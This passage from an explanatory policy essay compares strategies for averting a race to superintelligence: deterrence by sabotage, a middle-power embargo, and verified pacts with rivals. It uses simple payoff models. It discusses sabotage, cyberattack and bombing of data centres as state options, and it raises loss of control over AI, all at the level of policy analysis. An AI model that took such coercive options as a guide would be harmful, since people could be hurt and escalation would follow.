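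Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think even the winner of a race would probably regret it. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A side then does better by holding back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, even if the rival's choice doesn't depend on what it sees. This is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

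Whether China is racing is disputed. As evidence that it is not, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed in 2025 to modest government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and companies that gave their models away. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. They also cited looser American chip controls as a sign that Washington was not racing consistently, but the Commerce Department tightened the controls the next month. A Chinese official who had believed Washington was undecided would then have had reason to reconsider.

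### Threaten to sabotage any bid for superintelligence

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states stop one another from building superintelligence instead of trying to build it first. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would derail the project by covert sabotage or open cyberattack, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to build it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that threatening sabotage costs much less than an all-out race and is less likely to fail.

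A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it makes the project not worth pursuing, which is hard to do. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 10 to a government and the project costs 4. If sabotage would destroy the project for good, the government gives up when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 60%. If sabotage would only delay the project and cut its value from 10 to 8, the government goes ahead even if it is certain of being attacked.

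Sabotage would probably only delay a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any one data centre. As developers learn to spread training across many sites, an attack on any one site will do less damage. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces.

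They also see a risk of escalation. Better security could rule out covert sabotage and cyberattack, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. The threat could also make AI more dangerous, because each side would want systems built to prevail over the other's.

The threat also works only if everyone believes in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy, which makes a preventive war less likely but also the threat of sabotage less believable. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 reply to the proposal, titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

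Even a temporary halt caused by sabotage would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether the threat of sabotage or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They would consider sabotage most seriously if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked imminent.

By the earlier arithmetic, a rival that delays a modest pact by a year gains about 1% of what is at stake, so its threat to risk retaliation by sabotaging the project is hard to believe. The threat becomes believable when the project is nearly finished, but by then the project's owner has spent most of the money and has the most to gain by pressing on. A state that wanted to stop a rival early would have to name a threshold well short of superintelligence and show that it would act there, which might look to others like aggression.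 If the sabotage killed people, it might also make the other side more determined, as the East China Sea experiment suggests.

The proposal also conflicts with the entente. Allies that protected their data centres by spreading them out and promising joint retaliation would remove the threat meant to keep them from building superintelligence.

### Unite the middle powers

Middle powers such as Japan or the Netherlands may fear superintelligence in either superpower's hands. Alex Amadori and colleagues argued in 2025 that a coalition of middle powers could deter both superpowers from building it. Members would give up superintelligence themselves and restrict trade with any state that pursued it. Each new member would make the restrictions more costly to the superpowers, until both preferred to stop.

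Some middle powers have unusual leverage because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, and China has been trying for years to replace both. A joint embargo would therefore hurt either superpower, and it would be hard to portray as a grab for dominance, since its members would have given up pursuing dominance themselves.

However, the superpowers could pressure members one at a time. Suppose an embargo works only if at least eight of ten members take part. A superpower can break it by getting three of them to leave, which is much easier than confronting all ten. If stopping superintelligence is worth 5 units to each member and the pressure does 6 units of damage to each target, the three will leave. The coalition could respond by sharing the damage, which would total 18 units, or 1.8 for each of the ten members, well below 5. But the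 targets would have to trust the others to take on their share, and each of the others would be tempted to leave it to the rest.

The record so far suggests that the members would be exposed to outside pressure. China has withheld exports in disputes with Japan and the Netherlands, and the United States has restricted chip sales to its own partners. Several of the most useful members also rely on American military protection, and embargoing American companies would put that protection at risk. A new coalition would have no record of reliability, and in Johnson and Wolford's model, members of such a coalition are more likely to give way.

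Kazakhstan has managed to stay in both superpowers' groups, which is more encouraging. But a country that hedges to keep both superpowers interested has different incentives from one that embargoes both.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, instead advises middle powers to side with the United States, but on conditions. They would then have only one superpower to bargain with, and it would want what they have to offer. Forethought expects Washington to accept some limits in return for support. Partners would need to secure these limits early, because if the United States got far ahead, it would need partners less and have less reason to keep its promises. The result would look much like the entente to China, unless the conditions included restraint that Chinese officials could see and check.

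Pax Silica shows how hard this may be. Its members have minerals, factories and electricity that the United States wants, yet Washington has set most of the visible conditions. Joint demands would give them more leverage than separate requests but would face the same problem as the embargo, because Washington could offer each signatory a better separate deal.

### Bring the rival in

The last strategy includes the main rivals in the pact. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted an international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research toward superintelligence. Because members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. The drafters concede that governments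 don't yet have the political will for this.

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026, and Rendall and colleagues list it among calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide halt. Gan tested a pause using the project's scenario and found that, with his basic figures, a verified pact between two countries could hold until about month 19.

Each rival is expected to comply because it can see the other complying. In Katzke and Futerman's account, this could start with one side committing to hold back if the other does, which would give the other good reason to commit too. A public statement is a weak commitment of this kind, like the AI companies' conditional pledges.

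Aschenbrenner gives the main reason to doubt the strategy. Any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign will also understand what it could gain by cheating, and being a few months behind might mean losing for good. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than now, when developers use the same models and data centres to serve customers and to help build the next models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let someone build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Chip inspections would therefore become less useful over time, a separate problem from the growing stock of compute in Gan's model.

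A rival might also prefer to let others pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. If *C* is very high, both states pause. If it is low, and especially if neither state is far ahead, both race. In between, there can be a trust dilemma, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

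That last outcome threatens both the entente and a restraint pact. Suppose a laggard has a 20% chance of winning if it pauses alongside the leader and a 50% chance if it races against a paused leader, and that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If losing is worth nothing, the laggard races whenever it puts *C* below 3. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, it races only when it puts *C* below 1, meaning it thinks a catastrophe would be less bad than winning would be good. These chances are invented, but the rest follows the model. An agreement to share the benefits of AI can therefore partly substitute for inspection, if the laggard believes the agreement will be kept.

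Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. But their model depends on what decision makers believe, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet agreed to delay a training run.

As a smaller first step, governments could share methods for keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues suggest this, noting that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the sharer would benefit whatever the rival did in return. But sharing would be weak evidence of goodwill, because a hostile state would do it for the same reason. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a small improvement in safety can also tempt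 a laggard to use technology it would otherwise have left alone.

| Strategy | Who is outside | What the strategy signals | Expected response | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies lead, then offer terms | China and other adversaries | The coalition will win, and will share the gains with those who stop competing | Adversaries fail to keep up and accept | They strike or close the gap first, or reject a credible offer from a much stronger coalition |
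| Threat of sabotage | No pact is needed, and any state may be a target | A bid for superintelligence will fail | Governments stop short of it | A government carries on after sabotage, or nobody acts against a bid that everyone can see |
| Middle powers unite | The United States and China | Building superintelligence will cost trade and supplies | Both superpowers stop | Members drop out when a superpower pressures them separately |
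| The rival joins | Other states and their developers | Each main competitor will stop if the others do, and will let them check | Rivals comply, and outsiders join or lack the chips to compete | A member builds in secret without being caught, or an outsider catches up |

### How much a lead is worth

All four strategies depend on what rivals think a lead in AI would be worth. Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was two or three decades ahead and it lost 292 soldiers while killing at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough.

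Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state's advantage may depend on how far it leads its rivals rather than on reaching some threshold first. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft would make a large lead hard to keep, since AI companies cannot yet stop the best-resourced spies from copying their models. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

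If a modest lead is worth little, the entente cannot dictate terms, but a rival also has little reason to attack it. The threat of sabotage becomes less necessary and less believable. Middle powers have less to fear from either superpower and less reason to accept hardship for an embargo. Of these strategies, the pact that includes the rival benefits most, because cheating is less rewarding, as Gan found for countries of equal capability.

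Neither the alliance statistics nor the surveys measure the value of a lead in AI, and players of Intelligence Rising learned that value from the game's rules. Real rivals will have to act on their own estimates of it, which a coalition can influence. If a coalition tells its voters that it will win a permanent advantage, it may also convince its rival, giving that rival a reason to race or strike before the coalition has anything to offer.
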